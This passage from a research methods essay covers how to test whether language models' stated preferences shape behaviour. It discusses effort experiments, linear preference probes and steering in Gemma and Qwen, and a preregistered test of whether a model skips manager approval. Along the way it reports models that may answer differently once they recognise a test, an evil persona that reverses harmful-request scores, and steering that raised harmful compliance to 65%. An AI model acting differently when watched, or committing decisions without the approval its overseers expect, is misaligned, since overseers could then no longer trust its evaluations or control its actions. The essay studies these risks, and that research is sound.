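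Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder. They ranked outcomes for each model, such as saving 1,000 people from a particular country or adopting a particular policy. The model then wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, supposedly for a competition. If its entry won, the sponsor would fund a named outcome. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three model judges compared the two texts in both orders without knowing which outcome each was written for.

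Across 8,400 comparisons, the texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time. A result like this could mean only that the tasks left no room for improvement or that the judges couldn't recognise it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed the prompt in other ways and judged the texts with the same procedure:

| Change to the prompt | Win rate (95% interval) | Clear improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
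|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 0 |
| Added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 25 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 10 |

Attaching a harmful outcome to the prompt made the essays worse, with a win rate of 40.5% against those written with no outcome attached, so the models could clearly vary the quality of their work and the judges could detect the difference. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing raised the win rate. The interval rules out an average win rate much above 54%, but the test could miss an effect as small as the one Slama and colleagues found on reading questions.

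One remaining objection is that a model may not believe that an essay will save 1,000 lives. A commenter in *Do LLMs have desires*, an online discussion of the work, noted that such stakes are hard to make realistic in a writing task. The reply was that a more explicit prompt might cue the model to do what the researcher seems to want. The other objection is that working harder for an outcome is only one way to act on a preference. Given the results on advice, refusals and random picks, Zhou and Ackerman go too far in concluding that coherent choices are no evidence of an effect on behaviour in other contexts. Betley and colleagues also report, from an exploratory experiment, that models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

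The behaviour a researcher tests should therefore follow from the preference. A model that prefers to work without approval should skip approval when it has the option, but there's no reason to expect it to write a better budget. As few other things as possible should influence the behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict their choices in games, and compared the predictions with the choices only in the final rounds, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the models gained for themselves.

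### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look for whatever drives its choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let them choose which to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks. Then they showed the model one task at a time, with no choice to make, and recorded its activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads. A probe, here a simple linear formula, learned to predict the utility from them:

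predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant and w holds the weight of each activation. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector.

The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks that were not in its training data. On topics left out of training entirely, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

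The probe might predict a model's choices without detecting anything like a preference. If a model prefers mathematics, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers representing its content. The encoder plays no part in the target model's choices, so if the second probe predicted them equally well, the content of the tasks would be enough to explain the first probe's success. The second probe did worse for both target models, especially on topics left out of training.

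How much this comparison proves depends on how strong the encoder is. In an earlier version, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a small encoder's predictions correlated only 0.35 with Gemma's utilities on new topics, against 0.82 for the probe on Gemma itself. A reader objected that the encoder was too weak for a fair test. A much larger encoder came close to 0.63, the correlation for a probe on Gemma before its later stages of training. Gilg and colleagues used this larger encoder in the final paper, and they acknowledge that a probe trained to predict utilities may find some evaluation in an encoder's output too.

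A better test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. One such test compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics, each followed by a response that fulfilled it. Under Gemma's ordinary persona, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 higher. The encoder's probe scored them lower under both personas. The two sides probably differed in style because a model wrote the harmless versions, but that difference stayed the same when the persona changed, so it cannot explain the reversal. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

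Gilg and colleagues also used the preference vector to steer Gemma. As Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added the vector to its activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the direction and strength of the steering, the chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The method failed on Qwen, so the evidence that the vector controls choices comes from one model. Adding the vector also affected behaviour other than task choice, raising Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Gilg and colleagues don't rule out that steering works partly by making a task more salient.

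These results are good evidence that Gemma's choices depend on an internal evaluation, which is a much stronger finding than coherence alone. They don't identify what the model is evaluating. If Gemma prefers polished prose, a probe could detect that preference, and steering along the probe's direction could change which task Gemma picks. For the event-budget items, a researcher could train a probe on unrelated tasks, then use it to score tasks with and without approval, each written in one version by a person and in another by a model. This would help separate a preference about approval from a preference about style.

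### When the items look like a test

Slama and colleagues say that a model may infer that a prompt comes from researchers and not from a real user, and that the effect on their results is unclear. A model that recognises a test may answer differently, for example by choosing the option it predicts its developer would approve of. Few real users ask an assistant to choose between two versions of a task, so a model may recognise any forced-choice item as a test.

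Model-written items could be easier to recognise as tests if their scenarios are unusually tidy or resemble published tests. A classifier distinguished Perez and colleagues' model-written questions from human-written ones with 99% accuracy, which shows that a text can contain signs of its author. But detecting that a model wrote an item is different from recognising the item as a test, and a clumsy human-written item may also look like a test.

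A researcher can compare model-written and human-written items directly by having a model and people write items for the same scenarios. In a separate context, the target model labels each item as coming from a test or a real user. Including real requests shows whether it can distinguish the two at all. Suppose it labels 60% of the model-written items and 30% of the human-written ones as tests, and its choice rate is 0.78 on items it labels as tests and 0.62 on the others, whoever wrote them. The overall rates are 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.72 for model-written items and 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.67 for human-written ones. The five-point gap would look like an effect of authorship, but the difference in how often the model labels items as tests could account for all of it.

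Items that look like tests may differ from the others in other ways, so the researcher should also present the same pair of options in a plain question and in a realistic request from a manager, and compare the choice rates. If behaviour in a follow-up task agrees with the score but the model recognised the follow-up as a test too, the agreement may reflect only how it behaves in tests.

### A prediction fixed in advance

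For the event-budget items, the target model's overall rate of skipping optional approval is poor evidence, because a model that simply finishes tasks quickly will skip any optional step. A better prediction is about which tasks it will finish alone. This also needs only one target model, because the comparison is between scenarios. The researcher should record the plan before the target sees any of the follow-up tasks:

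1. **Score each scenario.** Write items for 100 scenarios that vary in subject and stakes, and calculate a separate choice rate for each. If the target leans the same way in all of them, there is no variation to predict from, and the researcher has to compare several target models instead.
2. **Build a real task for each scenario.** The target receives files, a spending limit and two tools, one that commits the decision and one that sends it to a manager. The manager replies at once, and both routes take the same number of steps, so a liking for short tasks favours neither. People write the requests, which don't mention approval or resemble the items. Run each task ten times.
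3. **Check that the behaviour can change.** In a separate set of runs, tell the target to consult the manager or to use its own judgement. If this barely changes what it does, the tasks are insensitive and the main result can't count for or against the preference. Zhou and Ackerman's appeal for effort served the same purpose.
4. **Check that both measures are reliable.** Split the trials for each scenario into halves and correlate them, because unreliable measures could hide a real relation.
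5. **Compare with another model's scores.** The target may skip approval for a memo's font and seek it for a lease because almost any model would. Its own choice rates should therefore predict its behaviour better than a different model's choice rates do, by a margin set in advance.
6. **Set the thresholds.** Correlate the choice rates with the share of runs in which the target commits the decision itself. The researcher might count the prediction as successful if the whole 95% interval lies above 0.2, and as failed if the whole interval lies below it. With 100 scenarios, success takes an observed correlation of about 0.39 and failure takes one of about zero or less. Anything in between leaves the question open.

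Suppose the choice rate is 0.75, the target responds to instructions about consulting the manager, both measures are reliable, and the correlation is −0.05. The interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.15. This result counts against a preference for working without approval that carries over from the items to real tasks. The researcher can still report that the model picks the "yourself" option in three out of four trials, but should not use that figure to predict when it will ask for approval.
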